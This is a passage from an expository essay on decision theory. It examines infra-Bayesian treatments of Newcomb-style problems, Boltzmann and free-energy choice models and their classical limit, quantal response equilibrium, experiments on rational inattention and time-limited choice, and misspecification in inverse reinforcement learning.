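Another treatment of the problem, which assumes a perfect predictor, relies more on credal sets. If the agent treats the prediction as unknown, the lowest reward is $0 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so maxmin recommends taking both. Infra-Bayesians avoid this with the Nirvana trick, which assigns infinite utility to the impossible cases in which the prediction is wrong. Those cases then no longer affect the minimum, which is $10 for one box and $1 for both, so maxmin recommends taking one.

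A critic can object that this amounts to evidential decision theory, which rates an act by the outcomes the agent should expect given that it performs the act, and which also recommends taking one box. Assigning infinite utility to wrong predictions has the same effect here as giving them a probability of zero. Aryal and colleagues accept that the two theories agree on this problem, but say that evidential decision theory misrepresents the causal structure and can go wrong in similar cases.

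A more specific reply uses counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An evidential decision theorist who has just seen tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps to the plan that was best before the flip. Planning to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so the agent pays.

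The reply does separate the two theories. However, a Bayesian who chooses a complete plan before the flip and sticks to it also pays. This approach, called updateless decision theory, needs only a single probability distribution, so counterfactual mugging gives no reason to replace that distribution with a set.

The difference between a set of distributions and a single one appears in Newcomb's problem when the agent doesn't know how accurate the predictor is. Suppose the accuracy could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. Always taking one box earns at least $5 on average, and always taking both earns at least $2. Deciding by a fair coin flip, which the predictor cannot foresee, earns $5.50 on average at every accuracy, so maxmin recommends flipping the coin. As Kosoy notes, randomizing can be strictly better than any definite choice for an agent with a credal set, but never for a Bayesian. A Bayesian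 with a uniform prior over the same range would take one box and expect $7. That Bayesian averages $9 if the predictor is right 90% of the time and $5 if it is only guessing, while the infra-Bayesian averages $5.50 in both cases.

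## What do Boltzmann and free-energy models recover at zero temperature?

Boltzmann and free-energy models relax the classical assumption that an agent always picks its best act, whereas infra-Bayesianism changes how the agent represents uncertainty.

Under the Boltzmann choice rule, which the noisy walker followed earlier, the probability of act x is

p(x) = exp(β × U(x)) / Σ exp(β × U(y)), summed over all the acts y,

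where U(x) is the expected utility of x and β is the inverse temperature. Suppose an agent has three acts, with utilities 1, 0.8 and 0.

| β | Act worth 1 | Act worth 0.8 | Act worth 0 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.976 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| 50 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 | almost 0 | above 0.9999 |

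The relative probability of two acts depends only on the difference in their utilities. If the best act's utility exceeds the second best's by 0.2, then at inverse temperature β it is exp(0.2β) times as likely to be chosen, which is 2.7 times at β = 5 and about 22,000 times at β = 50.

### The free-energy objective

The free-energy model reaches this rule through Ortega and Braun's trade-off between expected utility and information cost. Write p0 for the agent's prior tendency, or default behavior. The agent chooses new probabilities p to maximize

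F[p] = E_p[U] − (1/β) × KL(p‖p0).

The first term is the average utility under p. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p departs from p0:

KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x)/p0(x)).

It is zero when p equals p0 and positive otherwise. The name "free energy" comes from physics, where it means the part of a system's energy that can do useful work (Gottwald and Braun, 2020, *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*). It equals the total energy minus temperature times entropy.

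The best p follows from a short calculation. Define

p*(x) = p0(x) × exp(β × U(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p0(x) × exp(β × U(x)) over all acts. Taking logarithms and solving for U(x) gives U(x) = (1/β) × [log(p*(x)/p0(x)) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective gives

F[p] = (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(p‖p*).

The first term does not depend on p, so for positive β, F is highest when KL(p‖p*) is zero, which happens only when p = p*. If p0 is uniform, it cancels from the numerator and denominator of p*, leaving the Boltzmann rule.

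With the three acts, a uniform default and β = 5, an agent that follows its default scores 0.60. An agent that always picks the best act gets a utility of 1, minus a penalty of log(3)/5 = 0.22 for choosing with certainty, so it scores 0.78. An agent that chooses with the Boltzmann probabilities scores 0.84.

### The three limits

The formula for p* explains the three limits described earlier. If an act is worse than the best by d, the ratio of its probability to that of the best is proportional to exp(−βd), which goes to zero as β goes to infinity. As β goes to zero, exp(β × U(x)) goes to 1 for every act, so p* approaches the default. As β goes to minus infinity, exp(−βd) grows without bound, so the worst act takes all the probability. For negative β, the last term of F[p] changes sign, so p* minimizes F.

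The limit contains slightly more than the classical theory when several acts tie for best. Expected-utility maximization permits any of them, but the free-energy agent chooses among them with probabilities proportional to their default probabilities p0. Suppose two acts tie for best and have default probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. In the limit, the agent picks them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives the limit as a uniform choice among the best acts, which is correct only if the default assigns those acts equal probability.

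A default that gives the best act zero probability is a more serious exception. p* then gives that act zero probability at every β, and in the limit the agent chooses the best act its default allows. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) builds this restriction into its definition of deciding, in which an agent narrows down its options and never restores one it has excluded. If the default gives the best act even a tiny positive probability, the agent's choice converges to the classical one, but slowly as β grows. For example, if the default gives an act worth 1 a probability of one in a million and an act worth 0.8 a probability of one half, β must exceed about 66 before the agent is more likely to choose the better act than the other.

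### Zero temperature for acts, infinite temperature for the weather

So far U(x) has been an expected utility, so the averaging over uncertain outcomes took place before β entered. The framework can also handle the outcomes itself, using the separate setting for observations mentioned earlier. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, call this setting μ and give an act the value

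(1/μ) × log Σ P(w) × exp(μ × U(x, w)), summed over the outcomes w.

For the walker who leaves the umbrella at home when the probability of rain is 0.6, this is (1/μ) × log(0.6 + 0.4 × exp(10μ)).

| μ | Value of leaving the umbrella | Choice, if taking it is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | Take |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | Take |
| 0 | 4 (the expected utility) | Take |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | Leave |
| Infinity | 10 | Leave |

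Expected-utility maximization therefore requires β to go to infinity while μ goes to zero. If both go to infinity, the walker plans as though the weather will certainly be dry. Zero temperature alone recovers the classical theory only if the modeler has already supplied expected utilities.

### Any bounded penalty has the same limit

The classical limit does not depend on the choice of KL. Take finitely many acts and replace KL with any penalty D(p) whose highest and lowest possible values differ by at most B. Let U* be the utility of the best act, let δ be the behavior of always choosing it, and let p_β be the behavior that maximizes E_p[U] − (1/β) × D(p). Since p_β scores at least as well as δ,

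E[U] under p_β − D(p_β)/β ≥ U* − D(δ)/β.

Rearranging gives

U* − E[U] under p_β ≤ (D(δ) − D(p_β))/β ≤ B/β.

The agent's average utility therefore falls short of the best by at most B/β, which goes to zero as β grows. If the best act beats every other by at least Δ, the probability of an inferior choice is at most B/(βΔ). With an irregular penalty, the score may have no maximum, but if the agent gets within 1/β of the score's supremum, its average utility still falls short of the best by at most (B + 1)/β.

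KL meets the condition whenever the default p0 gives every act positive probability. With three acts and a uniform default, B is log 3, or about 1.10. At β = 50 the bound limits the shortfall to 0.022, and the actual shortfall is about 0.00001. The shortfall shrinks much faster than the bound implies, but the theorem is enough to establish the recovery.

The proof does not require D(p) to measure information, deliberation or effort. For example, D(p) could be the average number of letters in the names of the acts the agent chooses. That penalty is also bounded, so an agent that maximizes utility minus D(p)/β still becomes a perfect expected-utility maximizer as β grows.

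A bounded divergence is sufficient for the shortfall to vanish, but not always necessary. The reversed divergence KL(p0‖p) is infinite for an agent that picks one act with certainty, but finite for an agent that picks the best act 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over all the other acts. Comparing p_β with the second agent shows that, as β grows, the shortfall eventually drops below any value above 1% of the range of utilities. Repeating the argument with 99.9%, and so on, shows that the shortfall goes to zero.

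Gottwald and Braun show the same convergence for costs based on KL divergence, Tsallis entropy and reversed KL divergence. Their example has three acts worth 0.8, 1 and 0.4, with default probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. As β grows, the agent's probabilities follow a different path under each cost, but all three paths converge to choosing the second act with certainty.

Reinforcement learning researchers use this freedom routinely. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) allows any strongly convex penalty with values between −B and B. Strong convexity makes the best behavior unique. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) covers a whole class of penalties, including both directions of KL, and describes the resulting change in the optimum as a bias to be quantified. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted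 Markov Decision Processes* (2024) says that entropy regularization introduces an error, because the new optimal behavior may not be optimal for the original reward. For someone who adds a penalty to make the classical answer easier to compute, the limit guarantees that the error can be made small, but it isn't offered as evidence that agents are really subject to the penalty.

Ortega and Braun use the limit differently. Their claim to recover classical theory appears in the abstracts of their 2011 and 2012 papers and of *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010). The claim is true of any theory in which an agent maximizes expected utility minus costs.

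### Rivals with the same limit

Some rival models have no penalty. In one, the agent makes a random error at a rate that shrinks as β grows. In another, it misjudges each utility by a normally distributed amount whose variance shrinks as β grows. In a third, it draws several acts at random and keeps the best. The table applies six rules to the acts worth 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Rule | Best act, β = 1 | Best act, β = 5 | Best act, β = 50 | Worst act, β = 5 |
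|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.46 | 0.73 | above 0.9999 | 0.005 |
| Normal noise with standard deviation 1/β | 0.49 | 0.76 | above 0.9999 | below 0.001 |
| Uniformly random choice at rate 1/(1 + β), otherwise the best act | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| Quadratic penalty, ½(Σ p(x)² − 1) | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed divergence, uniform default | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.061 |
| Best of β uniform draws | 0.33 | 0.87 | above 0.9999 | 0.004 |

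All six probabilities of choosing the best act go to 1 as the temperature goes to zero, so recovering the classical result doesn't favor any of these rules over another (the likelihood ratio between any two is 1). The rules differ in how often they lead to serious mistakes. At β = 5, the agent with random errors picks the worthless act about once in 18 decisions, and the agent with the quadratic penalty never does. We therefore need evidence about behavior at finite β to choose between the rules.

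The quadratic penalty, a form of Tsallis entropy, recovers the classical choice even more completely than KL does. It gives the best act a probability of exactly 1 from β = 5 onward, whereas the Boltzmann rule never does at any finite β. If closeness to the classical theory were the standard, the quadratic penalty would be preferable to KL.

Ortega and Braun use the last rule in the table to interpret β as the number of options an agent samples before it stops. They state a theorem that the difference between the free-energy probabilities and the best-of-β probabilities shrinks exponentially as β grows, for any sampling distribution that gives every act some weight. This is weaker support than it may seem, because both rules approach the same certain choice exponentially fast, so the difference between them must also shrink exponentially. At finite β they can differ a good deal. If the second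 act were worth 0.999 instead of 0.8, the Boltzmann probability of the best act at β = 5 would fall from 0.73 to 0.50. The best of five draws would still be the best act 87% of the time, because that rule uses only the order of the utilities.

The 2015 paper gives a sampling method that produces the free-energy probabilities exactly. The agent draws an act from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β × (U(x) − T)), where T is a target at least as high as the best utility. If it rejects the act, it draws again. With T = 1 and β = 5, it accepts the best act every time it is drawn, the second-best 37% of the time and the worst 0.7% of the time. It needs 2.2 draws on average. This counts in the model's favor because it shows how an agent could follow the rule without comparing every act. But the agent has to know a suitable target in advance, and raising the target to 1.2 would multiply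 the average number of draws by 2.7.

### Deriving the cost from axioms

Ortega and Braun also offer support that does not come from the limit, by deriving the form of the information cost from three axioms. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) gives an early version, and the 2012 version concerns the cost of narrowing down possibilities. Let ρ(A|B) be the cost of going from knowing only that B holds to knowing that A holds as well.

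- **Dependence on probability.** The cost is a real number that depends only on the probability of A given B, so ρ(A|B) = f(p(A|B)) for some function f.
- **Additivity.** Narrowing down in two steps costs the same as doing it in one, so ρ(A and B|C) = ρ(A|C) + ρ(B|A and C).
- **Monotonicity.** Reaching a less probable event costs more.

The axioms together imply that f(p) = −(1/β) × log p, with β positive. When an agent narrows down its options in steps, the probabilities multiply and, by additivity, the costs add, so f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Monotonicity then determines f up to the positive factor 1/β.

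If reaching an event of probability 1/2 takes 1 unit, we can find how many units an event of probability 0.1 takes by comparing powers of the two probabilities. The tenth power of 0.1 lies between 2⁻³⁴ and 2⁻³³. Ten steps of probability 0.1 must therefore take between 33 and 34 units, so one step takes between 3.3 and 3.4. Higher powers narrow the range to log₂(10) ≈ 3.32.

The same logarithm leads to the KL divergence. The penalty for moving from the default p0 to choosing x with certainty is −(1/β) × log p0(x). If the agent has already moved from p0 to p, the remaining penalty is −(1/β) × log p(x). The penalty for moving from p0 to p is therefore the first penalty minus the second, averaged over acts chosen with probabilities p, which equals (1/β) × KL(p‖p0).

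Additivity is the axiom that singles out KL, since the other two allow any decreasing function of probability, such as f(p) = 1/p − 1. Gottwald and Braun prove a corresponding result directly for costs of moving between distributions. In their setting, every cost that is additive when an agent splits a decision into stages is proportional to KL. Under other f-divergences, a broad family of costs, the cost of a single step is at least as high as the total cost of the stages.

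For example, suppose an agent starts with four equally likely acts and settles on one. It could do this directly, or first pick a pair and then one act from that pair. The quadratic penalty Σ p(x)²/p0(x) − 1 is zero when p equals the default p0.

| Cost | Four acts to one directly | Four to two, then two to one |
|---|---|---|
| KL, in bits | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

### Is additivity plausible on its own?

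One argument for additivity is that splitting a decision into stages should not by itself lower its cost. Under the quadratic cost, choosing a pair first lowers the total by one unit. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL may describe the smallest processing cost, the part that no strategy can remove. Their inequality supports this for cost functions in the family that assign 1 to a choice between two equally likely acts. Under these functions, choosing one of N equally likely acts, where N is a power of 2, costs at least log₂ N, which is the KL cost.

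Another argument for the logarithm comes from physics. Ortega and Braun consider a gas molecule in a box at constant temperature. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −log p, and compressing it in two stages takes the same total work as compressing it in one. They extend this to coins, doors and trains by giving each device its own conversion factor between information and energy. The logarithm is well motivated for the ideal gas process, but it applies to an agent's decisions only if the agent's effort follows the same law.

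The effort of a search is often not additive. Ortega and colleagues' 2015 paper models deliberation as repeated random draws until one lands in a target set. If the target has probability 1/8, the search takes 8 draws on average. If the agent could instead halve the possibilities three times, with an average of 2 draws per halving, it would need only 6, so the number of draws is not additive. The paper defines the cost as the logarithm of the expected number of draws, which is additive, but if every draw takes the same effort, the agent's total effort is proportional to the number of draws rather than to its logarithm.

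The structure of the options also matters. Gottwald and Braun point out that checking options one by one takes longer than searching a sorted list, where each comparison eliminates half of what remains. An agent looking for one item among eight may need to check them all if they are unsorted, but needs only three comparisons if they are sorted. The probability of the target is 1/8 in both cases, so the first axiom would require the same cost for both. That axiom is plausible for the amount of information in a choice, but much less plausible for the time or energy a particular agent spends finding the item.

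The earlier papers apply the same conditions to utility instead of cost, but reverse the direction, so more probable events have higher utility. In the 2010 version, the utility of coffee and a croissant equals the utility of coffee plus that of a croissant given the coffee, up to a constant. This is a reasonable way to add up gains in utility. The stronger assumption is again that the gain depends only on a probability, here the agent's choice probability. Someone who thinks that people sometimes choose badly for reasons unrelated to how much they want things will reject this assumption.

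The Boltzmann rule can also be derived without assuming an information cost. Ortega and Braun credit the economist Daniel McFadden with showing that it can arise when an agent misjudges utilities by random amounts that follow an extreme-value distribution. Another derivation starts from an observer who knows only the agent's average utility. Gottwald and Braun describe a counting argument for choosing the distribution that could arise in the most ways. For example, there are 90 orders in which six decisions divide evenly among three acts, but only one in which all six go to a particular act. By this argument, an observer who learned that the average utility was 0.76 would assign the three acts the probabilities in the β = 1 row of the first table. Here β is chosen to fit the average, so it implies nothing about the information cost of the agent's deliberation.

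The axioms give a reason to use KL that we can assess without knowing whether the framework recovers expected utility. Recovering expected utility doesn't support the axioms, because if we drop additivity and use the quadratic cost instead, the agent's choices change at finite β but the classical limit stays the same.

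## Can the temperature models be wrong about behavior away from the limit?

Behavior at finite β can count against a Boltzmann or free-energy model only if the model rules out some behavior. Economists have debated whether this is true of quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a theory of games that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995.

The classical theory for games is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's behavior is a best reply to what the others do. QRE adds random noise to the payoff a player expects from each action. Each player takes the action with the highest total and has correct expectations about how often the others take each action. If the noise is independent across actions and follows an extreme-value distribution, the players follow the Boltzmann choice rule. As β goes to infinity, the noise vanishes and behavior approaches a Nash equilibrium.

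QRE fits many laboratory games that Nash equilibrium does not, including auctions, bargaining and coordination games. Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote in 2004 that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash" and should replace Nash equilibrium as the usual benchmark.

### Noise that fits anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how much a good fit shows. Their Theorem 1 covers every finite normal-form game, in which finitely many players each choose among finitely many actions without seeing what the others choose. They proved that any behavior in which every player gives every action a probability above zero is a QRE for some distribution of noise with an average of zero. This holds even if the noise must either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action. The fit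 is limited only when both are required at once.

To prove this for two actions, suppose the first action is worth 1 less than the second. Draw ξ uniformly between −κ and κ as the noise on the second action. The noise on the first action is ξ + δ, minus 2κ if the sum exceeds κ. Adding δ shifts every value up, and subtracting 2κ moves the values above κ to the bottom of the range, so both noise terms are uniform between −κ and κ.

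Let δ = 1.5 and κ = 7.5. When ξ is below 6, the first action's noise is higher by 1.5, which more than offsets its lower payoff, so the player takes the worse action. When ξ is above 6, which happens 1.5/15 = 10% of the time, the first action's noise is lower by 13.5, and the player takes the better action. The player therefore takes the worse action 90% of the time. In general, this probability is 1 − δ/(2κ), so if δ is above the payoff gap, a suitable κ gives any probability between 0 and 1.

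Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a similar example with independent noise. The better action has no noise. Noise adds 2 to the worse action's payoff with probability 0.9 and subtracts 18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. The player again chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

In a game, a player's expected payoff depends on the other players. But once we have observed everyone's behavior, we can calculate each action's average payoff, so each player faces an ordinary decision and we can apply the same construction to one player at a time. A close fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for QRE in general, however often people play the game. Haile and colleagues argue that a test also needs assumptions about the noise, and that a good fit is informative only to the extent that those assumptions rule out other behavior. They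 do not regard this as a criticism of QRE itself.

### What the restricted versions rule out

Economists who fit QRE to data usually do make such assumptions. In most applications, they assume the noise is independent and extreme-value, which gives the logit form of QRE and leaves only β to estimate. For a player with three actions, the possible behaviors fill a triangle, because the three probabilities sum to 1. The logit equilibria generally lie on one or a few curves inside that triangle, so most conceivable behavior would refute the model.

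The logit form can still rule out very little in a particular game. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player where one action becomes unattractive as soon as the opponent might make a mistake. Above a certain β, the player almost never takes that action. In that range, the logit equilibria allow nearly any split of the remaining probability between the other two actions, as long as a particular one of them is at least as likely as the other. Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the range of outcomes a model allows in a game before being impressed by its fit.

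Goeree and colleagues drop the noise and put conditions directly on behavior. In a *regular* QRE, every action has a positive probability, and probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. An action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises, and actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones. The last condition, monotonicity, excludes a player who takes the worse of two actions 90% of the time.

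They use a version of matching pennies to show how much these conditions exclude. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row receives 9 for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. Column receives 1 when Row receives −1, and −1 otherwise. Up is better for Row if Column plays Left more than 1/6 of the time, and Left is better for Column if Row plays Up less than half the time. Monotonicity then requires Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Left between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. These ranges cover 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of all possible outcomes, so the other five sixths would refute regular QRE.

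Regular QRE also predicts that Row will play Up more often if Row's payoff of 9 rises. Row's Nash probability of playing Up stays at one half, because it depends only on Column's payoffs. Several laboratory experiments with games of this kind have found the increase that regular QRE predicts.

Monotonicity assumes that people choose better options more often, and ordinary-looking noise can violate it. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal noise whose variance is 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the others. The first option is chosen whenever its noise exceeds about 2, which happens about 26% of the time. (Goeree and colleagues put this probability near one half, which would need a much larger variance.) The second option is almost never chosen, although it is worth more than the first. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave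 this way.

Tests across several games are more demanding if the noise has to stay the same from one game to the next. The results Haile and colleagues collect are mixed. One group used a single noise distribution to explain how behavior changed with the payoffs in the traveler's dilemma. Another formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across their games. Many studies estimate a new β for each version of a game, which avoids this test.

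### A default that fits anything

The default behavior p0 in the free-energy model gives a modeler the same freedom as the noise in QRE. Suppose an agent's choice probabilities are p, all above zero. For any utilities U and any β, set

p0(x) = p(x) × exp(−β × U(x)) / (the sum of the same expression over all acts).

The model predicts choices proportional to p0(x) × exp(β × U(x)), where p0 is the agent's default. If the default is set proportional to p(x) × exp(−β × U(x)), where p(x) is the agent's actual choice probability, the two exponentials cancel and the prediction is exactly p. Suppose an agent chooses among acts worth 1, 0.8 and 0 with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so it usually takes the worthless act. With β = 5, a default of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997 reproduces these probabilities. In the model, the agent is making an effort to improve on a default that is even worse than its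 actual behavior.

The model can fail if p0 and β stay fixed while the utilities change. For two acts x and y, it implies

log(p(x)/p(y)) = log(p0(x)/p0(y)) + β × (U(x) − U(y)).

If we plot the logarithm of the odds of choosing x against the difference in utility, the points should fall on a straight line. The default sets the height of the line and β sets its slope, so two decisions determine the line and a third tests the model. If the model is right, an agent that chooses x 50% of the time when the acts are equally good, and 73% of the time when x is better by 1, will choose it 88% of the time when x is better by 2.

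### Separating β from the scale of utility

That test requires utilities known from another source. We cannot infer them from choices alone, because β and U enter the formula only as a product. If we double every utility and halve β, all the probabilities stay the same, so we cannot distinguish an agent that cares a great deal and chooses carelessly from one that cares half as much and chooses twice as precisely.

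Behavior alone does not determine even the sign of the inverse temperature β. Ortega and colleagues show that decision problems with inverse temperatures of 1, ½ and −1 can produce the same behavior if their utilities differ to compensate. For example, an agent with β = 1 that values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 73% of the time. An agent with β = −1 that values x at −1 and y at 0 also chooses x 73% of the time, even though it values x less than y.

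The default is just as hard to separate from utility when β is fixed. Halving an act's default probability has the same effect on choice as lowering its utility by log(2)/β. Watching someone order coffee every day therefore doesn't show, on its own, how much is habit and how much is taste. Varying β could separate the two, because β scales the effect of utility on the odds but not that of the default.

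Experimenters can give utility a scale by paying people. If utility is proportional to money, the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β predicts that people will choose much more accurately when the stakes rise. Someone who picks the better of two options 73% of the time should pick it more than 99.99% of the time after all payoffs are multiplied by ten. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt (2002) in which choices did not become less variable as payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred dollars.

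A power rule, with probabilities proportional to each payoff raised to the power β, fit those data better. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves its predictions unchanged. Its probability of choosing the best option also approaches one as β goes to infinity, so evidence at ordinary stakes again separated two rules that recover the same classical theory.

### Adding a second bus

The Boltzmann rule makes another prediction that can be tested without knowing β. With a uniform default, the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities and not on what else is available. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this property, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the basis of his theory of choice in the late 1950s, and Gerard Debreu criticized it in 1960. The standard counterexample involves a commuter choosing between a car and a bus.

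Suppose the commuter likes the car and a red bus equally, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. All three options have the same utility, so the rule gives each 1/3, and the car's share falls from 1/2. It would be much more natural for the car to keep its half and for the two buses to split the other half. Because the utilities are equal, the rule predicts 1/3 for the car at every value of β and in the classical limit.

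If the modeler can set the default probabilities p0 freely, the model doesn't predict what happens to the car's share. If p0 is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, the car's share stays at 1/2. Ortega and colleagues show more generally that dividing an option into several changes nothing if the option's default probability is divided among the parts. But the modeler could also set p0 to 1/3 for each option and report that the car's share should fall. The model makes a prediction only if the modeler first fixes a rule for setting p0, and that rule has to specify which options count as copies of each other.

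A default with fixed weights cannot keep the car's share at one half both when only the red bus runs and when commuters use both buses. The first case requires the car and the red bus to have equal weights, and the second requires the car's weight to equal the sum of the two bus weights. The blue bus would then have a weight of zero, and nobody would ride it. If commuters use both buses and the car's share does not change, that refutes every version of the free-energy model in which the default weights are fixed and the options are equally good.

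### Experiments on attention

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) tested a model related to the free-energy model, but one in which the modeler can't choose the default. In theories of rational inattention, a person decides how much to learn before acting by weighing better decisions against the cost of information. In the most common version, the Shannon model, this cost is κ times the mutual information between the state of the world and the person's signals. The resulting choices follow the free-energy formula with β = 1/κ, and the default must equal the person's average behavior over all the states, so κ is the only free parameter.

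Their subjects saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose between acts whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. In the first two experiments, rewards were points that raised the chance of winning a cash prize. Expected utility is proportional to that chance, which fixes the scale of utility.

In the first experiment, 28 subjects faced two equally likely states, 49 or 51 red balls. Act *a* paid 50 points in both states. Act *b* paid somewhat less than 50 with 49 red balls and slightly more with 51. Half of the trials also included act *c*, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. When there were 51 red balls, adding *c* raised the share of choices that went to *b* from 28.3% to 55.6%.

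This cannot happen under a Boltzmann rule with fixed utilities and fixed default weights, because a new option lowers the probability of every existing one. It also cannot happen in any model that adds random noise to utilities if the noise does not depend on the menu. Rational inattention can explain it, because act *c* makes it worthwhile to look carefully, and a subject who looks and finds 51 red balls prefers *b*.

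The results of the second experiment did not fit the Shannon model. The 52 subjects had to say which of the same two states they were in, and a right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Under the Shannon model, the log odds of a right answer are proportional to the reward. The table compares the average accuracy with the model's predictions when we set κ to match the accuracy at either the lowest or the highest reward.

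| Points for a right answer | Observed accuracy | Predicted, κ set at 5 points | Predicted, κ set at 95 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 61% |
| 70 | about 72% | above 99.9% | 69% |
| 95 | 75% | above 99.9% | 75% |

Subjects responded to the reward, but far too weakly for any single κ to fit. Averaging across subjects can exaggerate this weakness, because a group with different information costs responds more weakly than each of its members. Dean and Neligh therefore compared pairs of reward levels for each subject. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the Shannon model allows and 8 showed a significantly stronger one. Yet the behavior of 81% of the subjects was consistent with some cost of information.

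A third experiment, with 54 subjects, varied how likely the two states were. The Shannon model fit better there, though still imperfectly, and a wider class of cost functions makes the same predictions. In the last experiment, 23 subjects judged whether more than 50 balls were red, with up to 20 possible states. The reward for a right answer was the same in every state, so the Shannon model predicts equal accuracy in all of them. Instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from an even split. Telling 51 red balls from 50 is harder than telling 60 from 50, and mutual information does not account for that difference.

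The cost functions that fit best replaced Shannon entropy with a more flexible function and made similar states harder to distinguish. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), reaches the same conclusion. These results bear on the additivity axiom, which singles out the KL divergence in Ortega and Braun's derivation. The additive cost is wrong as a description of people's attention costs in this task. The better-fitting cost functions also give the classical choice when the cost of information goes to zero, so checking that the model recovers expected utility could not have revealed this failure.

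### Choosing under a time limit

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the free-energy model directly and got a more favorable result. They gave 30 people recruited online visual puzzles with eight possible answers, only one of them correct. After 90 training trials of 10 seconds each, each person did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing the length in advance.

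The model assigned one β to each time limit and one utility to each answer in each puzzle. It took p0 from how often the person gave each answer overall. Its average fitting error was 0.0347 bits, compared with 0.0498 bits for a Boltzmann rule with no default. With less time, people fell back on the answers they gave most often, as the free-energy model predicts.

This fit could have been poor. Five puzzles with three time limits and eight answers give 5 × 3 × 7 = 105 independent probabilities per person, and the model has 44 parameters: 35 free utilities, two free values of β and seven numbers in the default. The model also requires extra time to multiply the effect of utility on the log odds by the same factor in every puzzle. If going from 1.25 to 5 seconds doubles that effect in one puzzle, it has to double it in all of them.

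The comparison with the Boltzmann rule is weaker evidence, because the default adds seven numbers and Ortega and Stocker calculated both errors on the same choices they used to fit the models. They also had to choose the scale, setting β to 1 for a limit of one second, so only the ratios between the values of β are informative. From those ratios, β appears to grow roughly with the logarithm of the time limit, rising by about the same amount each time the limit doubles. Ortega and Braun had earlier related the model to a process in which evidence for one of two options accumulates until it reaches a bound. In that process, β is proportional to the decision time. The puzzles differ in having deadlines and eight answers, but a theory of how β depends on resources would have to explain both relationships.

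The inferred utilities are also hard to interpret. One puzzle that did not appear in training was the most common training puzzle with its colors reversed. Its fitted utilities were fairly flat, as if people hardly cared which answer they gave. They presumably wanted to solve it as much as the others but did not know how. The model can represent this lack of skill only through the utilities.

### Inferring goals with the wrong choice model

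The same confusion matters to anyone who uses a choice model to infer what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function, the numerical description of its goals, from its behavior. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine three common assumptions about behavior: that the agent behaves optimally, that it follows the Boltzmann rule applied to the long-run value of each action, or that it maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness at every step (causal entropy maximization).

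They suppose that a learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that perfectly explains the behavior under the learner's assumption. If that assumption is wrong, the reward function may be wrong too. Under the stricter of their two standards of success, the inferred reward has to rank all policies (complete plans of behavior) in the same order as the true reward. Under the looser one, it only has to agree about which policies are best.

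By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann assumption is robust only to a mistaken β, for the same reason that β is unidentifiable. Suppose a person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and has β = 1, so they choose tea 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 2 infers a difference in value of 0.5 instead of 1, which changes the scale but not the order.

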